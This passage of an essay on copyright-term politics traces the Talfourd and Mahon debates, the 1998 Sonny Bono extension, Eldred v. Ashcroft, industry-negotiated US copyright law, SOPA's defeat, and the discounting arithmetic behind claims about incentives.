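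If so, the booksellers recruited the people they said would benefit to speak for them. But the most important change came from Samuel Egerton Brydges, an author and publisher who sat in the Commons. On the bill's last day there, he proposed that copyright should continue for the rest of the author's life. Nobody had asked for this in six years of argument over library copies, and there is no record of a debate. The Lords then extended the benefit to living authors of older books. Deazley attributes the lifetime term to one member's opportunism, and it is hard to see it as capture.

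### Talfourd's authors

Thomas Talfourd, a barrister, critic and minor author, asked the Commons in 1837 for a term of the author's life plus 60 years. He personally favored perpetual copyright but knew Parliament would refuse it. Seville recounts in *The Statute of Anne* that Talfourd presented his bill as correcting an old mistake. He said authors had held perpetual rights in their works until the Statute of Anne, which was meant to help them, accidentally took those rights away.

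Authors supported Talfourd on their own behalf, not as fronts for the book trade. William Wordsworth wrote dozens of letters seeking votes. He also answered a printing workers' petition with a newspaper letter signed "A.B.", though his authorship was an open secret. The poet laureate, Robert Southey, wanted a term of life plus 99 years. He had compared the existing law to one that let a landowner use his own trees for 28 years and then gave them to the Carpenters' Company. Both poets had money at stake, but Wordsworth had held his views on copyright for decades.

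They also had a serious argument. Talfourd was most concerned about writers "whose reputation is of slow growth". A short copyright pays well for a book that sells at once, but poorly for one that readers take forty years to appreciate. Wordsworth told Parliament that a longer term would free writers from having to please the living generation.

Publishers and printers opposed the bill. Printing workers said it would discourage cheap editions, which gave them work. Radicals campaigning against "taxes on knowledge", such as the stamp duty that had made newspapers too expensive for most workers, joined them. One radical member of Parliament, Henry Warburton, argued that the state protected authors in exchange for reasonably priced books, citing the price controls of 1710. From 1838 to 1840, opponents sent Parliament almost 500 petitions with more than 30,000 signatures, while Talfourd's side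 sent 37 with 341 signatures. Radicals obstructed the bill in 1839 and 1840.

### Macaulay's reply

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and politician, defeated the next bill with a speech in February 1841. He agreed that authors needed payment and that copyright was the least objectionable way to provide it. But he called it a monopoly and "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers", and said it should last no longer than necessary. He argued that any natural right authors had to their works ended when they died, so Parliament was free to set whatever term would do the most good.

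Macaulay's main objection was that the last years of a long term would cost readers a lot and encourage authors very little. Few people work harder because someone they will never meet might be paid sixty years after their death. His example was Samuel Johnson, who died in 1784. Under Talfourd's bill, someone would still have owned the copyright in Johnson's works in 1841. Macaulay guessed that the owner would have been a bookseller who had got it, through two other booksellers, from Johnson's servant and heir. He argued that this prospect would not have pleased Johnson or led him to write another page.

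In 1812 the essayist Isaac D'Israeli had used John Milton's family to argue for longer copyright, writing that Milton's daughter would not have needed charity if the law had let her inherit *Paradise Lost*. Macaulay pointed out that Milton's granddaughter had been living on charity while a bookseller was still enforcing a monopoly of the poem, so the public paid for the book and also supported the poet's family. He also warned that heirs might suppress books that embarrassed them.

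Macaulay's examples show who might profit from a long copyright but do not prove that authors' families never would. An author can keep the rights, or sell them for more if they last longer. But publishers had said in 1818 that they would pay no more for a fixed 28-year term than for the older one, and in 1842 the former Lord Chancellor Henry Brougham predicted the same about a further extension.

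### The compromise of 1842

John Gibson Lockhart, editor of the *Quarterly Review* and son-in-law of the novelist Walter Scott, answered Macaulay in print. He pointed to the longer terms in other countries instead of arguing for perpetual property. France protected works for 20 years after the author's death and Prussia for 30.

Talfourd had left Parliament, so the historian Lord Mahon took over. He cut the proposed term to life plus 25 years, showed early drafts to the leading publishers and reworded the clauses they disliked. In return, Longman and another major publisher, John Murray, organized petitions from across the trade. Macaulay proposed a fixed 42 years instead. He said that counting from death protected an author's immature early works for longer than the better later ones. The prime minister, Robert Peel, suggested combining the two plans, and Parliament settled on life plus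 seven years or 42 years, whichever was longer.

The Act also required a publisher that had bought the copyright of an existing book to get consent from the author, or the author's representative, for any extra years. The author could therefore ask for a share. The Lords had tried to solve the same problem in 1710 by returning the second 14-year term to living authors.

It is difficult to call this capture by publishers, because authors led the campaign, the trade fought them for years, and the final term was much closer to Macaulay's figure than to Talfourd's. But the authors could not win until the publishers joined them. Talfourd had sincere, famous supporters and a moral argument but failed in every session, while Mahon, who also had an organized industry behind him, succeeded in a single session. This fits quite well with Yandle's theory that a lasting rule needs both the Baptists and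 the bootleggers.

### America follows, then falls behind

In 1790 Congress copied the British model of 14 years plus 14. Noah Webster, who wanted his dictionary and spelling books to provide for his family, lobbied for the 1831 increase to 42 years (Rosen, 2025, *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen*). By the end of the century many people thought even 42 years was too short, and some, including the suffragist Susan B. Anthony, argued for perpetual copyright (Rosen, 2025).

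By then, supporters of longer terms could also point to an international standard. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that most major literary countries joined from 1886, came to require protection for the author's life plus 50 years. The United States stayed out and chose 56 years in 1909. In 1976 it adopted life plus 50 for new works, in an Act that trade groups had helped draft. Works already in copyright got 75 years from publication instead of 56. From 1962, Congress had passed a series of short extensions to keep old copyrights from expiring before the new Act was ready.

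Mickey Mouse first appeared in cinemas in *Steamboat Willie* in 1928, so the 1976 Act moved the end of his copyright from 1984 to 2003. But Rosen found that Disney was not among the organizations pushing for a longer term, and that the most notable of those organizations was perhaps the Christian Science church.

### Europe sets a new standard

Most members of the European Community protected works for life plus 50 years in the early 1990s, but Germany protected them for life plus 70. This made trade awkward, because a publisher could freely print a book in one country and infringe copyright by selling it in another. A single term of any length would have solved the problem. The 1993 directive set the term at life plus 70, which avoided taking rights away from German owners. It also revived copyrights that had expired in some member states but were still running in another, so some books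 left the public domain.

The directive put pressure on the United States through an exception in the Berne Convention called the rule of the shorter term, which lets a country stop protecting a foreign work once its copyright expires at home. The directive required member states to apply this rule. For example, American copyright in a song published in New York in 1925 by a composer who died in 1970 would have ended in 2000, and a European country applying the rule could have stopped protecting it then too. A French song with the same dates would have been protected until 2040.

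American owners therefore had a real grievance, but Congress could give them another 20 years of royalties from Europeans only by making Americans pay royalties for another 20 years too, on both American and foreign works.

### Who wanted the extension of 1998?

The copyrights closest to expiry mostly belonged to the music business. Songs from 1923, such as "Yes! We Have No Bananas", were due to enter the public domain at the end of 1998. George Gershwin's "Rhapsody in Blue" would have followed a year later. Songwriters and their families began pressing for an extension in 1993 through ASCAP, a society that collects royalties.

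At hearings in 1995, Congress received testimony and letters from musicians including Quincy Jones, Bob Dylan, Don Henley and Stephen Sondheim. Dylan wrote that he had expected his songs to stay in the family, but they would enter the public domain while his grandchildren were still teenagers or young adults. Jones had become a father again more than 45 years after publishing his first song, and said his youngest child would be only 30 when his early work began to lose protection. Henry Mancini's widow made a similar appeal. These witnesses were asking for themselves and their children, not acting as a front for someone else, but they spoke mostly about songs that had already been written. The composer Alan Menken made an argument that applied to future work, saying that people choosing a career consider whether it will support their families after they die.

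Disney came to the campaign later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Wins Big in Battle to Keep Company Icons*, Disney's president, Frank Wells, asked the company's lawyers in the early 1990s how to keep its characters out of the public domain, and reportedly called this the most important issue the company faced. Disney studied other legal options and did not decide to seek a new law until 1996. Europe's extension had convinced the company that it could claim to be defending American musicians and artists as well as itself. Copyright in the first Mickey Mouse films was due to expire at the end of 2003, and in Pluto, Goofy and Donald Duck by 2009. When the law came before the Supreme Court, analysts thought Disney would lose at least a billion dollars in revenue within a few years if the Court struck it down.

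Disney's lobbyist Preston Padden worked with Jack Valenti, the head of the film industry's trade association. In 1998 Padden arranged for Disney's chairman, Michael Eisner, to meet Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate. Lott then supported the bill to extend copyright terms.

Rosen (2024), in *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?*, argues that Disney was one member of a broad coalition, not its leader. The dates support this, since Congress held its hearings a year before Disney had firmly decided to seek a law, but they do not show whether the bill would have passed without Disney. According to the Eagle Forum (1998), a conservative group that opposed the bill, it spent months stuck in the judiciary committees, and Lott's support may have helped move it forward. Rosen also thinks the fixation on Mickey Mouse benefits technology companies such as Google, which profit from creators' work while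 the public worries about Disney.

### How the bill passed

Librarians and consumer groups opposed the extension. CBS News' *Copyright Extension Bill OK'd* reported that the librarians' association asked its 54,000 members to call their representatives. The opponents won an exception that gives libraries, archives and schools more freedom to use works in the last 20 years of their copyright.

The National Restaurant Association's members wanted to play radio and television in restaurants and bars without paying songwriters. Its allies in Congress insisted that this exemption pass together with the copyright extension. After ASCAP and the restaurants agreed on a compromise, the extension became law with the exemption attached. Restaurants did not particularly object to longer copyright, but they could block the bill until they got something for themselves. People who might have reprinted or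 adapted old works had no comparable organization.

The House first approved the bill by voice vote in March 1998. On October 7 the Senate passed the final version by unanimous consent and the House by another voice vote, so neither chamber recorded how its members voted. President Clinton signed it on October 27. Congress named the law after Sonny Bono, a singer turned congressman who had co-sponsored it and died that January. Howard Coble sponsored it in the House and Orrin Hatch in the Senate, though some later accounts call Bono its author or chief sponsor.

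Nova Southeastern University takes the lack of recorded votes as a sign of overwhelming support. The lack does show that nobody in either chamber cared enough to demand a count, but that could be because members agreed with the policy or because the remaining opponents were too weak to make a vote worthwhile.

### What the money can prove

Disney spent $1.5 million on lobbying in 1997, according to ProMarket, and made about $800,000 in political contributions over the 1997–98 election cycle. Its political action committee gave to 10 of the House bill's 13 initial sponsors. It also gave to eight of the 12 Senate sponsors by CBS News's count, or nine by ProMarket's. Disney gave Coble $5,000 and Hatch $6,000, while Time Warner gave them $7,000 and $10,000. Lott received $1,000 from Disney on June 16, the day he became a co-sponsor.

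Larger figures need care because they may include spending unrelated to copyright extension. Sprigman (2002), in *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain*, suggests that "more than $6.3 million" in donations from Disney and its allies may have prompted Congress to act. That sum includes all contributions from a group of studios, record labels and political committees, whatever their purpose. Nova Southeastern University looked into a similar claim about a "Disney group" and found that the group included broadcasters, who often fight the music industry over royalties. Disney's own lobbying total also covers every federal issue it lobbied on that year.

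The contributions show that Disney and Time Warner wanted good relations with the people handling the bill, but not that anyone changed position because of the money. Hatch and Coble chaired the Senate committee and the House subcommittee that dealt with copyright, so media companies had reason to give to them in any year. Companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. Comparing the votes of members who received money with the votes of those who did not would help, but there were no recorded votes. The date of Lott's $1,000 contribution is suspicious, but the money could equally have been thanks for a decision already made.

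Influence can be cheap when nobody is spending against it, so it is a weak defense of the law to say that a Senate leader would surely cost more than $1,000. Disney's decision in 1996 and its approach to Lott are better evidence than the donations. They satisfy the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that requires an industry to have knowingly acted to change policy. It is less certain that Disney caused the change, given the songwriters' earlier campaign and Europe's example. The test also requires harm to the public interest, which depends on the law's effects.

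Supporters of the Act argued that longer copyright would encourage owners to restore decaying films and recordings. Sprigman replies that Congress could have offered the extra years only to owners who preserved a work and deposited a copy in an archive. That would have helped the public more than the Act did, since it gave every owner the extra years and required nothing in return. The Act did let some authors and heirs take back rights they had sold and keep the extra 20 years, but not for works that employees had made for a company.

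### Eldred v. Ashcroft

Eric Eldred published free online editions of books whose copyright had expired. The 1998 Act prevented him from adding works from 1923 onward, so he challenged it in court, represented by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. His supporters adopted the slogan "Free the Mouse".

The American Constitution lets Congress grant copyright for "limited Times" in order to promote progress. Eldred conceded that life plus 70 years was a limited time for future works, but he objected to extending existing copyrights. He argued that if Congress could lengthen a copyright whenever it was about to expire, the word "limited" meant nothing, and that a longer copyright could not encourage anyone to create a work that already existed. He also claimed that the Act violated freedom of speech. Seventeen prominent economists filed a brief on his side.

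In January 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a limited term need not be fixed forever. She relied heavily on history, noting that the first Congress had applied its 14-year term to existing works in 1790 and that later Congresses had treated existing and future works alike in 1831, 1909 and 1976. The majority also thought it was reasonable for Congress to match Europe's copyright term, and left legislators to judge whether the policy was wise. It rejected the free speech claim because copyright does not cover ideas and allows fair use of protected works.

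Justices Stephen Breyer and John Paul Stevens dissented separately. Breyer wrote that the Act had made copyright "virtually perpetual" (reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Justice Breyer's Dissent*). The extra years would go "not to authors, but to their heirs, estates, or corporate successors". Macaulay had said much the same about Talfourd's bill.

The majority treated earlier extensions as a reason to allow the next one. The decision is weak evidence for or against capture, because the justices asked whether Congress could rationally have believed that the law served a permitted purpose. A law can pass that test even if an industry wrote all of it.

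### Each longer term becomes the next argument

Lockhart had used French and Prussian terms to argue for a longer British one, and American songwriters used European terms to argue for a longer American one. In the 2000s European record companies made the same argument in the other direction, complaining that their recordings had only 50 years of protection while American ones had 95. In 2008 the European Commission proposed 95 years for Europe too, saying it would help session musicians and ageing performers. Governments and the European Parliament settled on 70 years in 2011. They also required record companies to set aside a fifth of their revenue from the extra years for session musicians, and let performers reclaim recordings that the companies no longer sold.

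Trade agreements then spread life plus 70 to more countries. The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a proposed agreement among twelve countries, including the United States, Japan and Canada. According to Nova Southeastern University's account of a leaked text from 2015, it required life plus 70 years, when Canada and New Zealand had life plus 50. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the remaining countries suspended that requirement. Japan still extended its term to life plus 70 in December 2018, which its separate agreement with the European Union also called for. Canada accepted the same term in its new trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, and applied it from December 30, 2022. Neither country revived copyrights that had already expired.

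Governments could agree on a shorter common term, but the Berne Convention sets only a minimum, and cutting a term takes money from identifiable owners who will complain. Lengthening it harms readers and later creators, most of whom never learn that they have lost anything. Trade talks strengthen this bias toward longer terms, because a government can accept a longer copyright in exchange for something unrelated, such as access to a market for cars or milk. The decision may then have little to do with whether the term is right for authors or readers at home.

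### Why the extensions stopped

Many observers expected American copyright owners to seek another extension before the extra 20 years ran out. The legal scholar Langvardt wrote in 2008 that further proposals were "a certainty". In 2017, ProMarket advised its readers not to count on Mickey Mouse entering the public domain. But Techdirt's *Hopefully For The Last Time* (January 2018) noted that talk of another extension had died down, and a year later works from 1923 became free to use. *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain on January 1, 2024.

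Rosen attributes this to the industry's other priorities. It was losing far more to unlicensed copying online than to expiring copyrights, and it wanted to change a 1998 law that protects websites from liability for what their users upload. When the US Copyright Office asked for comments on that law at the end of 2015, it received more than 92,000.

Disney also had less to lose than in 1998. It had bought Pixar, Marvel and Lucasfilm, and products featuring Mickey and his friends made up about a tenth of its retail sales by 2015. Expiry frees only the earliest version of Mickey, because later films remain in copyright. Trademark law also still stops others from passing off their products as Disney's.

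The opposition had become much stronger as well. Technology companies wanted freer use of copyrighted material, and by 2024 Google's parent company was worth about ten times as much as Disney. Copyright owners also lacked a longer foreign term to match, because Europe had stayed at life plus 70. They could have tried to create one through the Trans-Pacific Partnership. A leaked draft had proposed 120 years for corporate works, but the later text reduced this to 70.

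There is no good way to tell how much each of these mattered. Together they better fit Olson's account, in which an industry wins most easily when it cares a great deal and nobody else is organized. They count against the simpler theory that a rich incumbent gets an extension whenever its copyrights are about to expire. By 2018, the industry cared less about an extension and other groups were better organized.

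In 2025, Rosen still saw no interest in longer terms among the major copyright companies, which by then worried more about online platforms and the use of their works to train AI. On January 1, 2026, works published in 1930 entered the American public domain on schedule.

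## Who was in the room when modern US copyright law was written?

Most of American copyright law concerns who needs permission to copy, perform or broadcast a work, and who has to pay. In *Digital Copyright*, the law professor Jessica Litman (2006) found that since the early 1900s the affected industries had usually negotiated the text of these rules among themselves, and Congress had then enacted it. By the 1920s, these industries would unite against any copyright bill that a member of Congress had written without them.

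No industry will support a deal that leaves it worse off than existing law does. The negotiators therefore need some extra benefit to divide, and Litman found that it mostly comes at the expense of people outside the talks. The negotiators also settle disputes with very narrow exemptions. Suppose television stations want to copy films to insert commercials. The studios agree, as long as only stations may do it and each station makes a single copy and destroys it after six months. Neither side has any reason to word the exemption broadly enough for anyone else to use.

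### The conferences before the 1909 Act

In 1901 Thorvald Solberg, the first head of the US Copyright Office, began asking Congress for a commission to rewrite the law. The Senate committee in charge disliked the idea. It also thought Congress should not authorize a conference of interested parties, but said it would be delighted if the Librarian of Congress called one on his own initiative.

In 1905 the Librarian of Congress, Herbert Putnam, invited authors, playwrights, artists, architects, photographers, publishers, libraries and printers' unions to meetings in New York. Music publishers spoke for composers because the Library could find nobody else to represent them. Putnam did not invite the makers of films, phonographs or piano rolls (the perforated paper that operates a player piano), and none of his guests remarked on their absence.

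Courts had held that piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in a song. The conference's bill would have required the copyright owner's permission to make piano rolls or phonograph records. At hearings in 1906 the excluded companies protested loudly, and some witnesses alleged a monopolistic conspiracy. Two years later Congress had four rival bills, none with majority support. A representative of the songwriters then offered to negotiate, and the chairman of the House committee promised that the bill would pass if the two sides agreed. They settled on a compulsory license, which let anyone record a song for a fixed royalty. They also agreed that coin-operated music machines could play songs without paying. Congress passed the bill within a month of its introduction in February 1909.

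Film companies took no part in these talks and paid little attention to copyright until 1911, when the Supreme Court ruled that a film of *Ben Hur* infringed the novel. The producer paid $25,000 to settle. Film companies then asked Congress to limit their liability, theater producers objected, and the two industries worked out a compromise that Congress enacted in 1912. The compromise disadvantaged authors of nondramatic works, who had not been part of the dispute.

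An organized industry could still stop a bill that ignored it. Radio broadcasters walked out of the next round of talks in 1925 after a quarrel with ASCAP, which collected music royalties. They then fought the resulting bill for years, together with cinema owners and phonograph companies. The House passed an amended version in 1931, but it died in the Senate during a filibuster on another subject.

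### Twenty-one years of bargaining

The Copyright Office tried to avoid all this when it began work on a new law in 1955. Arthur Fisher, who then ran the office, commissioned more than 30 studies and wanted outside experts to advise on policy but not to make it. Fisher died in 1960, and the office's report, published the next year, recommended fairly modest changes. Many copyright lawyers said they would rather keep the outdated 1909 Act.

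Fisher's successor, Abraham Kaminstein, dropped the unpopular proposals and asked the industries to negotiate. His advisory panel grew from 29 people to more than a hundred. *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (Litman 1987) traces the main provisions of the 1976 Act to these talks and to later ones that Congress supervised.

| Group | What it received in the 1976 Act |
|---|---|
| Authors and composers | Federal copyright from the moment of creation, and a right to reclaim most works 35 years after signing them away |
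| Publishers and film studios | Broad rights over present and future uses, and no reclaiming of employees' work or some commissioned work |
| Printers and their unions | A few more years of a rule requiring American authors' books to be made in the United States |
| Jukebox operators | A flat royalty of $8 a year per machine (they had previously paid nothing) |
| Cable television companies | A compulsory license to carry broadcast programs |
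| Radio stations | No duty to pay performers or record companies for playing records |
| Teachers | A fair use clause that mentions classroom copies |
| Libraries | Permission to photocopy, under a long list of conditions |

Members of Congress worked hard on the Act, but mainly as mediators. One of them, Robert Drinan, told witnesses in 1975 to "settle your differences and come to us with a compromise". When jukebox operators refused to bargain, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee threatened them with full liability. The committees saw little justification for the domestic printing rule, and the State and Commerce Departments opposed it, but Congress kept it because publishers and printers had reached an agreement. Judges created the fair use doctrine, which allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Teachers and publishers agreed on the wording of the Act's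 fair use clause but still disagreed about its meaning, and Congress adopted the wording unchanged.

Congress asked whether the groups involved agreed on a rule, which is different from asking whether the rule was good for the country. But it does not appear to have sold its votes. Litman points out that many of these groups had no money for lobbyists and made no campaign contributions.

Some people with an interest in the law were missing. Painters and sculptors did not come, although the Copyright Office looked for representatives. Choreographers and computer programmers had no organization to represent them. A few groups claimed to speak for the public on particular points, but nobody represented readers, viewers and listeners in general. The negotiators presumably copied things at home like everyone else, but they said very little about private copying because their clients were arguing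 about commercial and institutional uses. Satellite broadcasters and makers of home video recorders could not have come to the early meetings because their industries did not yet exist.

### How the bargain failed satellite television

The negotiators did think about the future. In 1965 the Copyright Office's deputy head, George Cary, told Congress that nobody could predict how works would reach the public in 50 years, so authors should have rights over future uses too. He cited the 1909 exemption for coin-operated machines, which had seemed unimportant until manufacturers built the jukebox industry on it.

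Cary had a good point, but the Act applied it mostly in favor of copyright owners. It gave them rights broad enough to cover inventions nobody had thought of, while most exemptions covered only the businesses that had asked for them. The main exception was fair use, which is flexible but hard to predict. A new kind of business therefore usually had to get permission from every copyright owner, win in court or persuade Congress to add another exemption.

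The cable companies' license did not cover satellite television broadcasts to home dishes, and copyright owners sued the satellite companies. Those companies asked Congress for a similar license. Film studios and music publishers had little to lose, because they had no other practical way to collect the money. Broadcast networks and cable companies resisted. They did not own the copyrights in the programs, but they took part in the negotiations and did not want a new competitor.

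In 1988 Congress gave satellite companies a license with much higher fees than cable companies paid. They could supply network programs only to homes that could not get those programs by antenna or cable. During the 1990s this restriction kept them from offering customers their local stations, although the technology allowed it. Until Congress relaxed it in 1999, the restriction kept a newcomer out of an established market, as Stigler would have expected. It is hard to explain as a way to encourage people to make television programs.

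### The case for the bargain

The law professor Peter Menell gave a more favorable account in spring 2026, at a Berkeley symposium on the Act's fiftieth anniversary. According to Tushnet's *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026), a set of notes on the event, Menell argued that powerful industries had not simply run the process. He said that Hollywood did not get everything it wanted, that radio stations avoided paying for the recordings they played, that cable and jukebox companies did well, and that teachers, scholars and libraries could see fair use as a partial win.

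Barbara Ringer, who ran the Copyright Office from 1973 to 1980, wrote an estimated three-quarters of the Act and also defended it. *A Brief History of Copyright Revision* (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that she saw it as a shift away from publishers and toward authors. Before the Act, federal copyright generally began when a work was published, and by then the author had usually signed a contract with the publisher. Under the Act, it began as soon as the author wrote the work down. Ringer said the compromise had produced neither winners nor losers, though she was judging a law she had largely written.

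The drafts partly support her. Authors did gain a right to reclaim their work, but a weaker one than the Copyright Office had first proposed. Band (2026) compares the versions in *The 1976 Act Could Have Been Very Different*. The office's 1963 draft would have returned an author's rights automatically after 25 years, in a provision 93 words long. The enacted provision has 1,093 words, makes authors wait 35 years, and requires them to follow a complicated procedure. Penalties also moved in copyright owners' favor. In 1961 the office had suggested capping statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, at $10,000 for all the works in a lawsuit. The Act allowed up to $50,000 for each work if the infringement was deliberate.

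Menell and Litman largely agree about what happened. Tushnet remarks that Menell was telling much the same story as Litman in a different frame: groups that were organized and showed up got exemptions, and the law was balanced only among them. Menell's examples count against the idea that studios and publishers dictated the Act, but they do not show that it was balanced for readers or for the satellite companies that came later.

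Litman told the same symposium that even some insiders did not get what they bargained for. Authors believed they would get their rights back if they waited and followed the procedure. But the executives who had made the deal could not bind their successors. When songwriters reclaimed their songs, music publishers argued that they could keep collecting royalties on existing recordings, and in 1985 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

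### Record companies against performers

The 1999 law that helped satellite television also contained an unrelated amendment about works made for hire, which are works by employees and certain commissioned works. The people who create them can never reclaim the copyright. Under a 1965 compromise, a commissioned work could qualify only if both sides agreed in writing and it belonged to a listed category, such as translations or parts of films. The amendment added sound recordings to the list.

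Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, explained why this mattered in *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire* (2000). Record companies had never asked for a place on the list in the 1960s. They owned the studios and employed the engineers and backing singers, so they may have assumed that performers were employees too. By the 1990s many companies only funded and distributed recordings, which made it harder to call the performers employees. Most recording contracts still described the recordings as works made for hire, but a court might not accept that. Performers who had signed in 1978 could reclaim their recordings from 2013 and give notice from 2003. The amendment would have removed that risk for the companies just before the first notices were due.

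The companies also had a real problem. A recording may have several authors, including band members and a producer. If only some of them reclaimed their rights, two or more companies could end up selling the same recording. Peters accepted that this could happen, but she still called the amendment imperfect and rejected the claim that it was merely technical.

Congress had held no hearing on the amendment. After performers protested, Howard Coble, who chaired the House copyright subcommittee, held one on May 25, 2000. The singer Sheryl Crow testified for the performers, and Hilary Rosen for the Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade group. The House Judiciary Committee's *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000) records Coble's denial that anyone had slipped the words in on the last night of negotiations over the satellite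 bill. He said two staff members had raised the subject a few days earlier and nobody had objected. He had thought the amendment only confirmed existing practice, because the Copyright Office had registered recordings as works made for hire since 1972. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"* that the office accepted such registrations without checking whether the recordings qualified.

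Howard Berman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, conceded that the change was not technical, because there had been two reasonable views of the law and the amendment had eliminated one. But he denied any corrupt purpose and reminded the performers that they had benefited from the same methods. Celebrities had asked him to stop strangers from registering their names as web addresses. Congress added that protection to a bill on the House floor, and Berman said he would be amazed if even five members had known about it.

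Critics particularly blamed Mitch Glazier, who had been the subcommittee's chief counsel. He joined the Recording Industry Association in 2000 and now runs it. The move looks bad but does not prove that the job was a reward. The lack of a public hearing is stronger evidence against the process, because the people who would lose their rights had no chance to object beforehand.

At the hearing, Coble listed several laws that Congress passed "at the behest of artists", including the copyright extension of 1998. Record companies had wanted many of the same laws, so it was hard to tell whose interests Congress was serving as long as both groups benefited. In 1999 the companies and the performers wanted opposite things, and at first the companies got their way.

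Mary Bono, a subcommittee member and Sonny Bono's widow, said Congress should restore the earlier law, according to the trade-press report *War of Words Over Work for Hire* in Hits Daily Double. The companies and the performers then negotiated a repeal, which Congress passed in October 2000. Under the repeal, courts were to draw no conclusion from either the amendment or its removal. Performers could therefore again make their old argument for reclaiming their recordings, but they did not gain a clear right to do so. Their success fits Olson's theory, since they were relatively few, had a lot at stake and already had unions and managers to organize them. Their fame also made the dispute newsworthy.

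### The defeat of the Stop Online Piracy Act

Internet users had none of these advantages, and internet companies did not always defend them. During talks on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, copyright owners argued that a computer copies a work every time it displays it, so people could infringe copyright just by looking at a web page. According to Litman, who cites someone familiar with the talks, a Senate aide suggested a limited right to browse the web at home. Internet providers considered this right unnecessary as long as they were not liable for what their subscribers did.

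By 2011 the companies and their users had more in common. That October, Lamar Smith, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act, which targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and music or sold counterfeit goods. The bill would have let courts order American internet providers to block a site, search engines to remove links to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. Film studios, record companies, drug makers and several labor unions supported it. A Senate committee had already approved a similar bill without opposition.

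Google, Facebook and other internet companies objected to the costs and legal risks. Network engineers warned the blocking method would make the internet less secure, and civil liberties groups feared it would silence lawful speech. On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia closed for 24 hours in protest and helped American readers find their representatives' contact details. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected millions of signatures. Several senators withdrew their support that day, including Orrin Hatch, who had sponsored the copyright extension of 1998. Two days later, the Senate majority leader postponed the vote and Smith shelved the House bill.

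The protest was not the only cause. The White House had criticized the blocking provisions a few days earlier, and the bills' sponsors had already offered to remove or reconsider them. But the protest made millions of voters aware of what had been a dispute among industries. They overcame the obstacle Olson had described because websites they already used every day organized the protest, and taking part took only a few minutes.

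## Did longer copyright help creators and the public?

Supporters of the 1998 extension said it would encourage people to create new works and look after old ones. Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, told the Supreme Court during the *Eldred* case that it would probably do more harm than good. The economists usually disagreed about government, and Milton Friedman, who wanted much less of it, signed alongside Kenneth Arrow. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002) bases their argument on simple arithmetic.

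### What twenty more years are worth

Money received later is worth less than money received now. At 7 percent interest, a dollar due in a year is worth about 93 cents today, because 93 cents in the bank would grow to about a dollar by then. In general, a dollar due in n years is worth 1/(1 + r)^n today, where r is the interest rate. At 7 percent, a dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent today.

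Suppose an author publishes a book and lives for another 30 years. The old term of life plus 50 years protected the book for 80 years, and the 1998 Act protects it for 100. If the book earns $1 every year, the first 80 years of income have a present value of $14.22 at publication. The extra 20 years add 4.7 cents, or 0.33 percent. The term for a new studio-owned film rose from 75 years to 95, which adds 0.47 percent.

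For a book whose copyright is about to expire, the extra years begin at once. At a 7% discount rate, twenty annual payments of $1, starting next year, are worth (1 − 1.07^−20)/0.07, or $10.59, today. The extension is worth about 10.6 years of revenue to the owner, 224 times what it is worth to the author of a new book. As Eldred argued, none of that money is an incentive to write the book, because it is already written.

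| Interest rate | Years 1–80 of a new book | Years 81–100 | Increase | 20 more years for an expiring book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19.60 | $0.25 | 1.28% | $12.46 |
| 7% | $14.22 | $0.05 | 0.33% | $10.59 |
| 10% | $10.00 | Under $0.01 | 0.04% | $8.51 |

A lower interest rate would make the extra years worth more, but not enough to support the incentive argument. Even at 3 percent, which is low for something as risky as a book, they would add less than 5 percent. Assuming level revenue also overstates the extension's benefit, because most works lose their value quickly. Before 1976, American owners had to renew a copyright after 28 years to keep it, and fewer than 15 percent did, though renewal cost only a few dollars.

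Akerlof and colleagues also considered less direct ways that extending old copyrights might encourage new work. Expecting Congress to keep extending copyright gives authors little extra incentive, because at 7 percent interest even a perpetual copyright is worth only 0.12 percent more than a 100-year one. A studio does not need the windfall from an extension to fund a promising film, because it can already borrow or find investors, and the windfall does not make a bad project worth funding.

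### Who has a reason to lobby

We can use the same arithmetic to predict who will pay for a campaign. A company whose expiring catalogue earns $10 million a year gains about $106 million from a 20-year extension. A studio that expects a new film to earn $10 million a year gains about $660,000. Someone who has not yet written a book gains almost nothing. Few people would therefore pay to support a bill that lengthened copyright only for future works, while owners of old works have a lot to gain and need the law changed before their copyrights expire.

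The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis wrote the most thorough reply to the brief, *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright* (2004), but they agreed with it on this point. They observed that the people fighting on both sides had interests in old works, and they doubted that revenue in 2110 was much of an incentive for Eminem or Shania Twain.

Another brief on Eldred's side, the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Progressive Intellectual Property Law Association* (2002), proposed that the Court strike down only the retroactive extensions. It argued that Congress could then weigh authors' incentives against the public domain without pressure from the owners of old copyrights, but the Court upheld the whole Act.

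### The case for the extension

Liebowitz and Margolis objected that Akerlof and colleagues had measured authors' pay when they should have measured how many more works authors would produce. A small raise can increase output a lot if many people almost earn enough to write full-time. Readers would enjoy the additional books immediately, while the higher prices would not begin for 80 years.

This is a good argument for new works, and it only requires authors to respond in proportion to their pay. Copyright lets an owner charge more than a copy costs to make, so some readers who would have paid that cost go without the book. With a straight-line demand curve, those readers lose as much as the readers who do buy the book gain from buying it. Twenty more years of copyright raise that loss by 0.33 percent. If a 0.33 percent raise for authors also brought 0.33 percent more books, each as good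 as the others, the gains to readers would cancel the loss.

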